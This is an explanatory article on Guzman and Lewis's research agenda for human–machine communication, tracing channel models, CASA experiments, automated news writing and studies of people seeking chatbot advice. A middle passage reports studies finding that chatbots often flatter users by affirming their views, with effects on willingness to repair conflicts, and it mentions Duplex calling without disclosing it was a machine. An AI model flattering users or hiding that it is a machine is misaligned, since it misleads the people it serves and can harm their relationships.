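# Guzman and Lewis's research agenda for AI as a communicator (2020)

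## Before 2019: from computers as channels to machines as communicators

Human–machine communication (HMC), a young field within communication studies, is the study of how people make meaning in exchanges where at least one partner is a machine. Andrea L. Guzman and Seth C. Lewis set out a research agenda for the field in *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, which appeared online in 2019 and in print in 2020. They start by observing that AI designed to act as a communicator, such as a chatbot or a news-writing program, does not fit neatly into theories of communication between people. They ask how such AI works as a communicator, how people relate to it, and what it implies for the distinction between humans and machines.

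Guzman and Lewis both once worked in journalism. Guzman, of Northern Illinois University, wrote a doctoral dissertation on voice assistants such as Apple's Siri and studies how people perceive AI. Lewis, a former assistant sports editor at The Miami Herald, spent ten years at the University of Oregon and is now at the University of Virginia, where he works on AI, journalism and public life.

Automated earnings stories show the problem Guzman and Lewis took up. *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Journalism and Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Simon, 2022) describes how companies publish their earnings as highly structured data, which news organizations use software to turn into prose. Suppose a manufacturer reports a quarterly profit of $40 million, up from $32 million a year earlier, and a news site carries a story saying that profit rose 25 percent. The company's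 accountants supplied the figures and someone at the news organization set up a template months before, but no reporter wrote the sentence, so it is unclear who told the reader that profit rose. Readers may not notice, since much human-written financial news also follows templates and is hard to tell from the automated kind, according to the Tow Center's *For Journalists*, a guide to automated journalism.

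### Senders, channels and receivers

Communication researchers have usually answered such questions with a model that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver published in 1949. In this model, a sender selects a message, a channel carries it, and a receiver takes it in. Anything the channel does to the message counts as noise. The philosopher of technology David Gunkel (2012) recounts in *Communication and Artificial Intelligence* that later theorists complicated the model but kept the basic roles of sender, channel and receiver. Researchers treated print, the telephone, radio and television as channels.

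In 1968 J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor argued that the computer, a machine built for calculation, could extend face-to-face communication. ARPAnet, the precursor of the internet, began operating a year later, and people came to use it mainly to communicate with one another. By the early 1980s researchers were calling this kind of communication computer-mediated communication (CMC), which the linguist Susan Herring later defined as communication between human beings "via the instrumentality of computers."

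Gunkel argues that CMC kept the old model for such a different machine partly out of convenience, since the model already had a place for the computer. The model also fit the common-sense view of technology as a neutral tool that serves ends people choose. Once textbooks had adopted it, CMC became what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called normal science, with researchers working on the problems their shared framework raised and no longer debating the framework. They studied the quantity and quality of messages and the relationships between the people exchanging them. Robert Cathcart and Gary Gumpert had distinguished communicating *through* a computer from communicating *with* one as early as 1985, but few communication scholars pursued the second possibility.

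Under the channel model, the earnings program is a channel like the telegraph, so the sender must be a person. That person is hard to identify because the accountants did not write a story, the template's author did not know the figures, and an editor may not have read the text before it was published.

### Social responses to computers

While CMC researchers studied people communicating through computers, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University ran experiments on how people behave toward the computer itself. They took psychologists' procedures for studying how people interact and replaced one of the people with a computer. They called this line of work Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA.

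An early experiment, from 1994, examined whether people are polite to computers. A computer taught participants some facts, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Participants who rated the tutor on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on a combined index, while those who answered on an identical machine in another room gave it 4.5. People are kinder when they evaluate a teacher face to face, and they seemed to extend this habit to a computer, though each group had only ten participants.

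In *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 undergraduates ranked twelve items by their value for surviving in a desert, discussed each item with a computer, and ranked them again. A fixed rule determined how the computer's ranking differed from the student's, and the computer's comments were the same for everyone. Some students were told they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and others that only their own work would count. Those with a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, judged the computer's information to be better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its suggestions. Telling students that they and the computer belonged to the "blue team" had no such effect, although similar labels had worked in an earlier study of human groups. No students worked with human teammates for comparison, so the parallel with human teams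 rests on that earlier literature.

Nass and colleagues held that people behave *as if* computers warranted human treatment while knowing that they do not. They distinguished this effect from ordinary anthropomorphism. A driver who yells at a car does so briefly and knowingly, whereas the students' responses lasted through a session of about 50 minutes without their realizing it. Nass and Moon wrote in *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) that people "mindlessly apply social rules and expectations to computers."

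The politeness might still have been meant for the programmer. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested this by giving all participants an identical interaction but telling some that they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the programmers. If people have the programmer in mind anyway, the description should make no difference, but it did. It also made a difference in a second version that replaced the programmer with an imagined person on the network. The finding applies only loosely to the earnings story, because someone reading a finished article is not working with a machine that responds, and may think of the news organization before any software.

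Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the original politeness experiment with 132 people and did not find the effect, as both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to technology only while it is new to them. This explanation remains a conjecture because the replication tested only politeness, and participants used to networked devices may have assumed that the second computer shared its data with the first, and so been polite to both. Recent work is divided. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core of CASA as still valid, with desktop PCs as a possible exception, while *One size fits all?* (2026) found that people treated robots less considerately than they treat humans.

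HMC does not depend on how that dispute ends, because a person who is curt with a chatbot may still be communicating with it. The Stanford experiments gave evidence that people can direct social behavior at a machine itself, not only at someone behind it, but they did not settle whether communication theory should count the machine as a participant in the exchange.

### Gunkel's case for the computer as participant

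Gunkel took up that question in 2012, starting from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two unseen partners, and a machine replaces one of them. Gunkel points out that the machine is both a means of exchanging messages and one of the partners. Philosophers have argued ever since about whether success in the game would prove intelligence. Gunkel sets that debate aside, because machines already hold conversations with people, whatever goes on inside them, and the discipline studies communication.

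Gunkel's strongest point is that the changes a computer makes to a message can't be treated as accidental noise. The channel model can treat a telephone line's distortion of a voice as an accident, but people use computers precisely because computers sort, reject, reformat and answer messages. He quotes the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool, who wrote in 1985 that a computer lets a person receive "a message quite different from what any human sent." The earnings story fits this description well. Its statement that profit rose 25 percent was in neither the template nor the accounts, and it did not result from a malfunction.

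A defender of the channel model can reply that whoever wrote the template is indirectly the sender, because that person decided in advance what kinds of sentence the program could produce. This argument goes back to Ada Lovelace's nineteenth-century remark that a computing engine can only do what people know how to order it to do. It is quite plausible for a simple template, but becomes less so as the output gets harder to foresee, because the supposed sender then has less idea of what the message will be.

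Gunkel thought the change was already practical as well as theoretical. He cited spam, the filters that decide which messages reach a reader, customer-service chatbots and Siri. He also cited a 2012 estimate that 51 percent of web traffic was not human. The estimate is weaker support because it does not show how much of this traffic carried a message to anyone. Gunkel thought CMC would remain useful as a special case within a broader theory, as Newton's laws did after Einstein. He left that theory largely undeveloped, apart from raising some ethical questions about what people owe a machine that addresses them and how it should respond to them.

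### Guzman's factory machines and the definition of HMC

Guzman, whose master's thesis Gunkel had advised, extended the argument to machines that hardly speak. In *The Messages of Mute Machines*, Guzman (2016) argues that factory equipment communicates with the people who work beside it. Her argument starts from cybernetics, the mid-century theory of control and information in systems, where communication means conveying information in order to exert control. A production line does this when its machines set the speed of work.

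Guzman considered this definition too narrow because it leaves out what an exchange means to the people in it. She distinguished a *manifest* message, the surface content, from a *latent* one, the deeper cultural meaning. On a machine-paced production line, the manifest message is how fast to work, and the latent message is that the worker is not in control. An operator in charge of an automated plant gets the opposite latent message, that the operator is in control. Guzman drew on older studies of industrial work, which reported more powerlessness among people on automated lines and described workers tampering with machines to regain some control.

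The essay describes the agency of humans and machines as unequal and does not claim that machines intend anything. It also allows a machine to be both a communicator and a medium, since managers exert power over workers through the line that sets their pace. A program that writes earnings stories can likewise be both, because it produces the text while carrying out a news organization's decision to cover the company. Guzman herself made the connection to news-writing software. She suggested that researchers look beyond the quality of automated articles and study the points in production where people communicate with the programs, and how journalists then understand their own place in the newsroom.

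The essay's view of communication is too broad. Guzman counts even a mechanical guide that steers a worker's movements as sending a message, and by that standard it is hard to name a tool that does not communicate.

The researchers had begun to organize. A workshop in Puerto Rico in 2015 led to a conference in Japan in 2016, and Guzman (2018) collected work from that conference in *Human-Machine Communication*. She recalls in the preface that colleagues at first resisted the idea of machines as communicators, but less so as talking devices spread. Lewis became one of the organizers in 2017. Guzman's introduction defines HMC as "the creation of meaning among humans and machines" and the study of that process. This definition centers on meaning, whereas Shannon and Weaver's model centered on transmission. The field includes research on computers, robots and software agents that treats people's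 dealings with them as communication.

Guzman and Gunkel disagree about how far to carry over ideas from human communication. *Communicating through or communicating with* (Natale, 2021) compares their positions in a review of Guzman's collection and a 2020 textbook by Gunkel. Guzman wants one definition of communication for both human–human and human–machine communication, "as it should be if they are to occupy the same discipline." This reason, as quoted, concerns the coherence of a discipline and would not persuade anyone who doubts that machines communicate at all. Gunkel worries that a single definition would repeat AI research's old mistake of measuring machine intelligence against human intelligence. Still, one definition can cover two different processes. Lewis and Simon say that HMC does not equate human–machine with human–human communication, and that machines still serve mostly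 as mediators.

Natale is less sure that the machine's role as a communicator is new. Operators and equipment were already hard to separate in the telegraph and telephone networks, and people have long attributed personality to objects. He would rather widen the concept of a medium than treat AI as a complete exception to it. He also argues that the person in the exchange has a large part in deciding "who's a social actor". If so, one reader of an earnings story could imagine a reporter as the communicator, while another reader of the same story has a program in mind.

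### Automated journalism as a test case

Lewis, Guzman and Schmidt (2019), in *Automation, Journalism, and Human–Machine Communication*, applied these ideas to news. They argue that HMC can contribute much to research on automated journalism, because news-writing software takes over a task that people have long considered distinctly human. Their criterion is whether a technology is designed to function as a source of messages. Chatbots, social bots and similar technologies are, whereas earlier technologies were message channels. This test is narrower than the one in Guzman's factory essay, because a lathe is not designed to be a source of messages. The result also does not depend on what each reader believes.

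Under the old model, the communicator in the earnings story is the news organization, or someone in it, and the program is equipment. Under HMC, the program is a communicator because it does the writing a reporter used to do and the reader makes sense of what it wrote. Lewis and colleagues add that a technology in this role may still mediate between people, so the news organization remains part of the account. In a University of Oregon article about his research, Lewis called the change "a fundamentally different kind of switch" because it gives technology a role in communication that people had hardly imagined for it.

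The new answer matters mainly because it changes what researchers ask. If the program is equipment, they can study how it affects the speed, cost and accuracy of news. If it is a communicator, they also have reason to ask whether readers regard it as a source, what sort of relationship readers form with it, and how reporters see their own work once software does part of it. The 2019 article offers this view as a starting point for theory. Calling the program a communicator does not settle who is accountable for the text. If the program printed $40 billion instead of $40 million, HMC researchers would identify it as the writer of the sentence, but the news organization would still have to publish the correction.

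## The 2020 article: three sets of questions about AI as a communicator

In their 2020 article, Guzman and Lewis extend the argument about news-writing software to AI in general, including virtual agents and socialbots (automated accounts on social media). They argue that communication theorists have mostly reserved the role of communicator for people, so theory has to change now that developers design some AI for that role. Lewis and Simon quote the article's description of these devices as "machine subjects with which people make meaning".

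The claim about theorists is a generalization, and Lewis and colleagues had qualified it in the notes to their 2019 article on journalism. They acknowledged that cybernetics already defined communication broadly enough to include machines and animals, but their complaint was about the discipline's guiding paradigm.

How much has to change is less clear. Lewis and Simon also quote the 2019 article's description of a "domino-like effect", in which a machine in a human role casts doubt on every part of theory that assumes communicators are human. This seems too strong, because a researcher can measure how well readers remember an earnings story without deciding who or what wrote it. The article's notes support the more modest conclusion that theorists should stop limiting technology to the role of mediator.

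In their 2020 article, Guzman and Lewis group their questions under the functional, relational and metaphysical aspects of AI. They report no experiment and leave the questions for other researchers to test.

### What counts as communicative AI

Guzman and Lewis call AI designed as a communicator *communicative AI*. Lewis and Simon say it can be a program that users see as a communicator in its own right, as they do with some chatbots, or one that takes a person's place within a larger process, as news-writing software does. In *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*, Guzman (2020) similarly includes technologies that exchange messages with people and those that perform "a communicative task on their behalf".

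Much AI does not meet the definition of a communicator. For example, a news organization may use machine learning to sort its audience into groups, but that software does not communicate with anyone. A program does not have to be conscious or intend anything to meet the definition.

The boundary with older technology is less firm. Lewis and Simon concede that car navigation systems have talked to drivers for years, and a system designed to tell a driver to turn left looks like a communicator by this definition. They answer that research on computer-mediated communication never allowed for a machine as a communicator. If so, some of the novelty is in the theory as well as in the machines.

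### A constructed example

In an invented example, Ruth has quarreled with her brother Tom, who promised to drive their father to a hospital appointment and did not turn up. That evening she describes the quarrel to a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot replies that it understands how she feels, says Tom may be ashamed rather than indifferent, and suggests phoning him the next day.

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people who had asked AI chatbots for advice about dealing with others. The participants were mostly Chinese and all between 19 and 30. They typically asked the chatbot to analyze the situation first, and then to suggest a strategy or help them rehearse a conversation.

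### Functional questions: how AI works as a communicator

The functional aspect covers how AI works as a communicator and how people make sense of it in that role. Gvoždiak (2025) describes all three aspects in some detail in *Pragmatics beyond humans*, a paper on language models and the study of language in use. One functional question, in this account, is whether the usual distinction between interpersonal and mass communication still fits.

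Ruth's conversation has features of both. The chatbot responds to her particular account in private, as a friend might, but one company supplies the same system to many people, and its decisions about tone affect all of them. An interviewee of Wan and Hwang worried about this, asking what new way of solving problems would be left if everyone used AI in the same way. Some researchers prefer to keep the old categories. *Rethinking Communication in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, builds on the distinction and describes AI as either communicator or mediator in each context. This is a convenient way to sort studies, but Ruth's chatbot would belong in both categories.

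Researchers also have to decide whether to judge AI by the standard of human conversation. Gvoždiak notes that they often do, although it may be a poor analogy for conversations that include AI. Judged as a friend, Ruth's chatbot has an obvious defect, since it has never met Tom and has heard only one side. Wan and Hwang's interviewees cared about other things. They felt they owed the AI no favor for listening, and one said it never got impatient. Several also valued it as a neutral third party, because friends and family tended to take their side automatically.

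They may have been wrong about the neutrality. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, cite growing evidence that AI systems frequently affirm the views of people who ask them for personal advice. A functional study therefore needs to look at both what a communicator does and what its users believe it does, since the two can differ.

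The remaining functional question is how people interpret a machine with human-like traits. Gvoždiak writes that Guzman and Lewis describe AI's position as hybrid, in that people recognize a machine but often perceive it through human-like attributes such as a voice or gendered language. Ruth knows she is using software, but the reply is in the first person and expresses sympathy.

To explain why the interpretation matters, Guzman uses an example from the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn. A customer who meets a human sales assistant may wonder who the assistant is, but already knows what the assistant is and roughly what people can do. With a robot, the customer has to work out whether it can talk or knows what the color blue is. People reach different answers. The communication researcher A. P. Edwards saw some people treat a humanoid robot as a person, others as something like a pet,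 and others as a computer.

### Relational questions: roles, power and the self

The relational aspect concerns how people associate with AI and, through it, relate to themselves and others. Lewis and Simon start from the social philosopher George Herbert Mead's idea that people learn who they and others are through social encounters. They ask whether encounters with machines have the same effect.

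Part of the answer depends on the machine's role. Designers have long modeled technology on human roles, especially the assistant, and have often given it cues that match stereotypes of human helpers. Public discussion also shapes these roles. Lewis and Simon mention the trade press's "robot journalists", which illustrators drew as androids in fedoras even though the software had no body and did only one part of a reporter's job.

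Roles also carry power, which Gvoždiak includes among the relational questions. An assistant takes orders, but when Ruth asks the chatbot what to do about Tom, she treats it as a counselor, and its opinion may sway her. The company behind the chatbot also has power, because it influences how readily the chatbot agrees with her. Researchers who studied only Ruth's conversation could miss this. Lewis and Simon acknowledge that HMC draws attention to individual encounters more than to larger influences, such as technology companies' control over the news.

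Some of Wan and Hwang's interviews bear on the sense of self. One woman said AI made her sound like a good communicator and then wondered, "is that really me?" Others believed they had absorbed what the AI taught them and could now manage without it. Those who found it most helpful tended to use it less over time.

Gvoždiak also lists a possible degradation of human roles. In Ruth's case, the role at risk is the friend or relative she would otherwise have asked. Ibrahim and colleagues tested something close to this in a three-week experiment with 1,364 people in the United States. Some participants discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic AI, which supported whatever they thought, and others with a neutral one. Two more groups had a challenging AI or no AI. Compared with the neutral group, participants with the sycophantic AI had a weaker preference for advice from friends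 and family over AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people.

These differences are small. Both groups also talked to an AI, so the comparison isolates the effect of constant agreement, not the effect of consulting a chatbot at all. The result supports a worry about one style of chatbot more than a general worry that AI degrades human roles.

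The advice might affect Tom too. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who received sycophantic advice about a conflict were 28 percent less willing to repair it when the chat was hypothetical and 10 percent less willing when it was live. Ibrahim and colleagues tested another 1,099 people and found that one conversation did not make flattered users blame the other person more, which would have been an obvious explanation. They also found no loss of perspective-taking.

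Wan and Hwang heard more hopeful stories. One blind man's parents had kept him from his grandfather's funeral. He believed they saw him as a burden until the AI suggested that they feared for his safety in the crowd and knew how hard the grief would hit him. He said this brought him closer to his family. But Wan and Hwang interviewed only people who had chosen to ask AI for advice, and did not hear from the parents. The content of the advice probably matters a lot. Ruth's chatbot suggested that Tom might be ashamed, and without that suggestion she could have been less inclined to call him.

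### Metaphysical questions: human, machine and communication

The metaphysical aspect concerns what communicating machines imply for the boundaries of human, machine and communication. Guzman notes that philosophers such as Aristotle and Descartes regarded communication as a defining human trait. Computers later took over mental work that people had assumed only humans could do, and AI researchers modeled further abilities, including conversation, on humans. Guzman writes that the dividing line in AI research, and now in HMC, is how people and computers communicate, no longer whether computers do.

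A skeptic could reply that Ruth made all the meaning herself, as she might with a horoscope, and that defining HMC with the machine as a partner in the exchange assumes what needs to be proved. Unlike a horoscope, the machine responds to what Ruth has just written. But a fitting response may still not be communication, and defining HMC this way doesn't establish that it is. Guzman and Lewis list communication among the things whose boundaries are blurring, so the skeptic's objection is a question within their agenda.

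Emotion is one of the older boundaries between humans and computers. Guzman summarizes it as the belief that humans can feel and express emotion and computers cannot. Ruth's chatbot complicates this belief because it produces expressions of emotion, and she cannot check whether it feels any.

Gvoždiak says that the blurring of human and machine has exposed the limits of ethical and legal frameworks modeled on people. If Ruth confided in a friend who then told Tom everything, she would know whom to blame. It is harder to say who owes her discretion when she confides in a chatbot, or who is responsible if its advice makes the quarrel worse. Lewis and Simon similarly ask who or what belongs in the byline of an automated news story and whether readers should be told that software produced it. Guzman and Lewis raise such questions in their agenda but give no rule for answering them.

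### Where the aspects overlap

Gvoždiak observes that the three aspects often overlap. For example, Ruth's chatbot replies that it understands how she feels. A functional study would examine how Ruth interprets this human-like phrase, and a relational study would examine whether it makes the chatbot a confidant. Whether a machine can understand a feeling at all is a metaphysical question, and Ruth's answer to it probably affects the other two.

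Researchers also sort the same material differently. Lewis and Simon discuss a question-and-answer tool that The New York Times launched during the COVID-19 pandemic, to which some readers submitted entire paragraphs. They treat this as a sign that readers approached the tool partly as if it were human, and file it under the metaphysical aspect. It would fit equally well under the functional one. (It is also weak evidence, since someone with a complicated question might type a paragraph into any search box.)

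Joy, Sheehan and Ammari (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, derive a type of user uncertainty from each aspect. They classify uncertainty about how to phrase a request as relational, although the 2020 article's abstract suggests it is functional. They admit that the types overlap in some cases, since a user whose request fails may not know whether the wording was bad or the device lacked the ability.

The overlap does little harm as long as researchers use the aspects to come up with research questions. It becomes a problem if they measure each aspect separately and compare results across studies, because two studies of "relational" effects may have measured different things.

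### AI-mediated communication and the drafted message

Hancock, Naaman and Levy published a related research agenda, *AI-Mediated Communication*, in the same month that Guzman and Lewis's article appeared in print. They define AI-mediated communication (AI-MC) as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. Gmail's suggested replies are an example. They exclude Siri and Alexa, which do not represent another person, but acknowledge some overlap with HMC. They also exclude email filters and the ranking of social media feeds, because a field that included every such algorithm would be too large to be useful.

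Suppose Ruth decides not to phone. She asks the chatbot to write Tom a conciliatory message, changes one sentence and sends it. Hancock and colleagues offer several dimensions for describing such a case, and five apply as follows.

| Dimension | What it describes | Ruth's message |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | How much the AI changes the message | High, since the chatbot wrote nearly all of it |
| Media type | Text, audio or video | Text |
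| Optimization goal | The effect the AI is meant to help achieve | Making peace with Tom |
| Autonomy | How far the AI acts without supervision | Low, since Ruth read and edited the draft |
| Role orientation | Whether the AI works for sender or receiver | Sender |

Researchers in CMC have usually assumed that a message expresses its sender's goals, and that its receiver takes it that way. Hancock and colleagues ask whether that assumption still holds when AI writes part of the message. Tom may treat the warm tone as evidence of how Ruth feels, even though it came from the chatbot. He may also reply in the same tone, since people in conversation tend to adopt each other's language. If he suspects AI was involved, he may think Ruth made less effort, or blame her less if he takes the message badly. In an early experiment, people held their partner less responsible for a failed conversation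 if AI had suggested replies.

Later findings give Ruth some reason for caution. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) summarizes research in which recipients saw AI-mediated messages as less authentic, especially emotionally charged ones such as apologies. People who accepted more AI suggestions in their emails also felt less like the authors. But most of Wan and Hwang's interviewees said they would take another person's use of AI as a sign of effort. These results may be compatible, because the interviewees all used AI themselves, mostly wanted ideas from it, and generally disliked having it supply the words in close relationships.

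Under HMC, Ruth's conversation with the chatbot is communication in its own right, even before Tom receives anything. Guzman's definition also covers the drafting, because the chatbot performs a communicative task on Ruth's behalf. Hancock and colleagues use similar wording, so the two agendas do not conflict over this case. The chatbot is a communicator in its conversation with Ruth and at least partly a mediator between her and Tom, a combination that Lewis and colleagues explicitly allow.

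The agendas no longer both cover the case if Ruth follows the chatbot's advice but writes to Tom in her own words. No AI has modified, augmented or generated the message, so the case falls outside AI-MC. Having an AI correct a spelling mistake would count as AI-MC, even though the advice may have changed far more of what Tom reads. Wan and Hwang call this kind of advice AI-guided communication, and distinguish it from both AI-MC and HMC. The distinction from AI-MC is useful, but the one from HMC is hard to maintain, because they call the AI a "reflective interlocutor" and HMC researchers study machines as interlocutors.

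HMC is less helpful about Tom, who has exchanged no messages with the chatbot and may not know that Ruth used one. Its relational aspect includes how users relate to other people, but from the user's side. Hancock and colleagues ask more directly what the receiver ought to know. They think labeling every autocorrected message would be absurd, but they recall the criticism Google received in 2018 for demonstrating Duplex, an AI assistant that booked an appointment by phone without identifying itself as a machine. They also suggest that people may accept AI help in business, where they expect strategic self-presentation, and find it deceptive between romantic partners, from whom they expect authenticity. If the same holds for siblings, Ruth has more reason to tell Tom about the draft than she would have to tell a customer.

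## 2020 to 2022: first studies, a proposed fourth dimension and rival models

Guzman had begun collecting evidence on one of the agenda's questions before it appeared. Her 2020 study of ontological boundaries, the lines people draw between kinds of being, examines how people tell humans and computers apart and whether this affects how they use communicative AI. Its interviews came from her 2015 dissertation on voice assistants and a project on news-writing software that she began in 2018.

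### Where people draw the line

Guzman approached people in libraries, transit stations and other public places in a large Midwestern city. During a longer interview, she asked them, "What is the difference between humans and computers?" She analyzed the 73 interviews in which this subject came up, 46 of the 64 from the first project and 27 of the 29 from the second. She first grouped the answers by the differences people named, then compared them with the boundaries AI researchers had discussed.

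| Difference | Share naming it | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 44% | Computers retain information but cannot ask whether it makes sense |
| Emotion | 44% | Only people feel compassion and empathy |
| Autonomy | 26% | People can change their minds, while computers follow their programming |
| Origin | 18% | People make computers |
| Tool and tool-user | 14% | Computers exist to serve people |
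| Inherent flaws | 12% | People make more mistakes than computers do |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because over half of the participants named at least two differences. The differences in the last two rows did not appear in the AI literature Guzman had reviewed, although the idea of people as tool users is more than a century old.

People who named the same difference between humans and computers often disagreed about what it meant. Carol and Nicki both named intelligence, but Carol thought human brains were smarter, while Nicki thought computers had something like a bigger brain. Amy believed machines could make hard decisions better because emotion does not interfere. Devon thought the lack of emotion made their judgment worse, and compared it to carrying out King Solomon's order to cut a baby in half.

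Guzman argues that some of the boundaries are blurring. Her best evidence is Rosa's comment that Siri's jokes were "bridging the line between technology and human emotions." Other interviewees dismissed such displays as false empathy. The interviews show that people disagree about emotion, but they are weak evidence that the boundary has changed, because there are no earlier answers to compare them with.

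Communication did not emerge as a boundary. Guzman's explanation is that she had been interviewing people about machines that communicate, so they had little reason to say that machines can't. The finding therefore may not show public support for HMC.

Some people's answers matched their behavior. Dolores said that a computer needs instructions for everything and cannot think, "that didn't work, so let me try something else." She thought computers were not smart enough to converse with people, and she avoided Siri. Nicki, by contrast, used Siri often, sometimes to check what a person had told her.

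Guzman concludes that beliefs about humans and computers help people decide whether and when to talk to a machine. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, because for this part of the analysis she used only accounts that were consistent with a participant's answer about how humans and computers differ. Someone who thought computers were stupid but often talked to Siri would have been left out. Using a machine could also shape these beliefs, for example if Dolores had tried Siri, found it frustrating and drawn a conclusion about computers in general.

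Guzman gives the percentages only to show roughly how common each view was. With 73 participants, the gap between 14 and 12 percent is one person. Two thirds of the participants lived in urban areas and two thirds had at least a bachelor's degree, so other groups might answer differently.

The technology has also changed. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, describe AI agents that pursue goals over many steps and adjust to feedback, which is roughly what Dolores said a computer could not do. The answers about autonomy are probably more out of date than those about origin, since people still make computers.

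### A fourth dimension for journalism

Lewis and Simon used the agenda's three aspects to sort the uses of AI in newsrooms. Under the functional aspect, they asked how AI changes the way journalists gather, filter and distribute news. Some tools speed up existing work, such as software that transcribes interviews or reads articles aloud. Others work on a scale no staff could match. Reuters' News Tracer searches social media for emerging stories and assesses whether they are newsworthy and true. Perspective, from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, identifies hateful comments for newspapers such as Le Monde.

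Not all of these examples fit their own definition of communicative AI. Perspective, for example, classifies comments, and neither readers nor moderators converse with it. The chapter's discussion of the functional aspect is closer to a general survey of AI in newsrooms.

Lewis and Simon's relational examples are closer to the agenda. Journalists may expect software to take over routine work and leave them the interesting parts, or they may fear that it will replace them and begin to doubt their value. Lewis and Simon point out that even mistaken expectations about the technology can affect what news organizations invest in.

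In discussing the metaphysical aspect, Guzman and Lewis cite studies in which readers, at least in some circumstances, could not properly tell stories written by software from those written by human reporters. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether readers trust automated news less.

A researcher could answer all of these questions without deciding whether the journalism was good. Lewis and Simon therefore add a normative dimension, which concerns what counts as good journalistic work. They start from the media scholar Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's minimal standard that journalism should provide relatively accurate, accessible, diverse, relevant, timely and independently produced information about public affairs.

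The automated earnings story shows what the standard adds. The story can report accurately, within seconds, that profit rose 25 percent. But if the company made the extra money by selling a factory, and the template has no place for that fact, the story repeats the company's figures and leaves out the news. A study of readers' and reporters' reactions alone could miss the problem, because readers might find the story clear and reporters might be glad not to have to write it.

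Lewis and Simon expect AI to help meet Nielsen's standard in some cases, for example by catching errors or giving reporters more time for work machines cannot do. They also warn that AI can repeat and amplify biases in its training data. This worries them particularly in journalism, because many news organizations already have poor records on inclusion in staffing and coverage, and communicative AI adds another voice to what they publish.

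The proposed fourth dimension may not be separate from the other three. Lewis and Simon treat whether to tell readers about automation as part of the metaphysical aspect, although it is also a question about good practice. Gvoždiak finds ethical and legal questions in the original agenda. The addition is still useful because it brings in a standard from outside communication theory. Researchers who study AI in medicine or teaching would need a different standard, because this one uses criteria for good journalism, such as timeliness and independence from the people in the story.

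### Single encounters and larger structures

Lewis and Simon end by objecting to HMC's focus on individual encounters. They think larger forces probably matter much more to the news, such as technology companies' control, the decline of traditional business models and the differences between national media systems.

The relational aspect partly addresses this objection. Gvoždiak says it includes power, and Lewis and Simon themselves start from the idea that social encounters together make up society. A researcher studying this aspect can therefore begin with one encounter and examine who set its terms.

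Suppose a newspaper loses advertising, closes its business desk and buys software that writes earnings stories from a large technology company. A relational study could show how the remaining reporters regard the software, whether they still see business news as their work, and how much say the vendor has over what the software writes. It would not explain why the advertising disappeared or why so few companies could supply the software. Interviewing more reporters wouldn't help, because the causes lie in markets they may know little about.

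The objection therefore holds against anyone who expects HMC to explain what is happening to the news as a whole. It is weaker against a researcher studying how people work with the software once it arrives. Still, it is hard not to expect the broader explanation from HMC, since Lewis and Simon describe the field as covering the implications of these encounters for society at large.

A single study can connect the two levels. In *Substance, Discourse, and Practice*, a review of communication research on automation, Barbour, Jensen and colleagues (2023) describe Bailey and Leonardi's earlier work on how engineers adopted automated tools. The engineers' choices depended on conversations with colleagues and vendors, but also on safety regulations, professional standards and how their occupations divided work. Barbour and colleagues also cite Graham Murdock's more demanding call in 2018 for research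 to "match the scope and ambition of the companies" building AI.

Lewis and Simon raise a second doubt about what HMC offers the journalists it studies. They do not resolve it, and working reporters will find few answers in their chapter.

### Banks and de Graaf: roles by function

Guzman's participants sorted communicators into humans and computers. Banks and de Graaf (2020), in *Toward an Agent-Agnostic Transmission Model*, propose that researchers stop using this distinction to assign roles in communication. They return to Shannon and Weaver's model, which they consider neutral, and argue that the disciplines have applied it selectively. Communication scholars reserved the roles of sender and receiver for people, while engineers gave those roles to machines and treated people almost as noise.

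Their alternative is to look at what each participant does. They suggest three functions that people and machines can both perform:

- **Agency** is the capacity to make a difference through action.
- **Interactivity** is the potential for a series of exchanges in which each message depends on the one before.
- **Influence** is the potential to have an effect on the other participant.

They illustrate the approach with a smart toothbrush. In the usual analysis, the person brushing is the source, the toothbrush is the channel, and an app receives the data and gives feedback. But the toothbrush can also be a source that sends information to its own software. The software then sends a reminder beep to the person, who is now the receiver, with the toothbrush as the channel.

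People can change roles too. A witness who memorizes a license plate to tell the police is acting as a channel. Banks and de Graaf argue that researchers overlook such cases when they decide in advance which roles belong to people.

Banks and de Graaf want to examine what a device does rather than what it is meant to do, whereas Guzman and Lewis's approach depends on whether developers designed a technology to communicate. Focusing on what a device does is an advantage with devices that nobody designed as conversational partners, and it avoids guessing at a developer's intentions.

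A drawback of this approach is that it makes the field very wide. One of Banks and de Graaf's examples of agency is a speed bump, which makes drivers slow down. Requiring interactivity as well would exclude the speed bump, since it does not adjust its message to the driver's reply, but they do not say whether a sender needs all three functions or how much of each. They present the functions as a starting point for later theory.

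The earnings program makes a difference by writing the sentence, and the sentence may influence someone to buy shares. But the finished article does not respond to its reader, so the program is weak on interactivity. The model does not yet have a threshold for deciding whether the program is the sender.

The model also leaves out people's beliefs about the technology, which Guzman's interviews suggest are important. Dolores avoided Siri because of what she thought a computer was. A researcher could correctly assign every role in an exchange with Siri and still not understand why she refused to take part. The model is more useful for describing who does what in an exchange than for explaining how people feel about it, and a study might well need to do both.

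### Sundar and Lee: communicator or mediator

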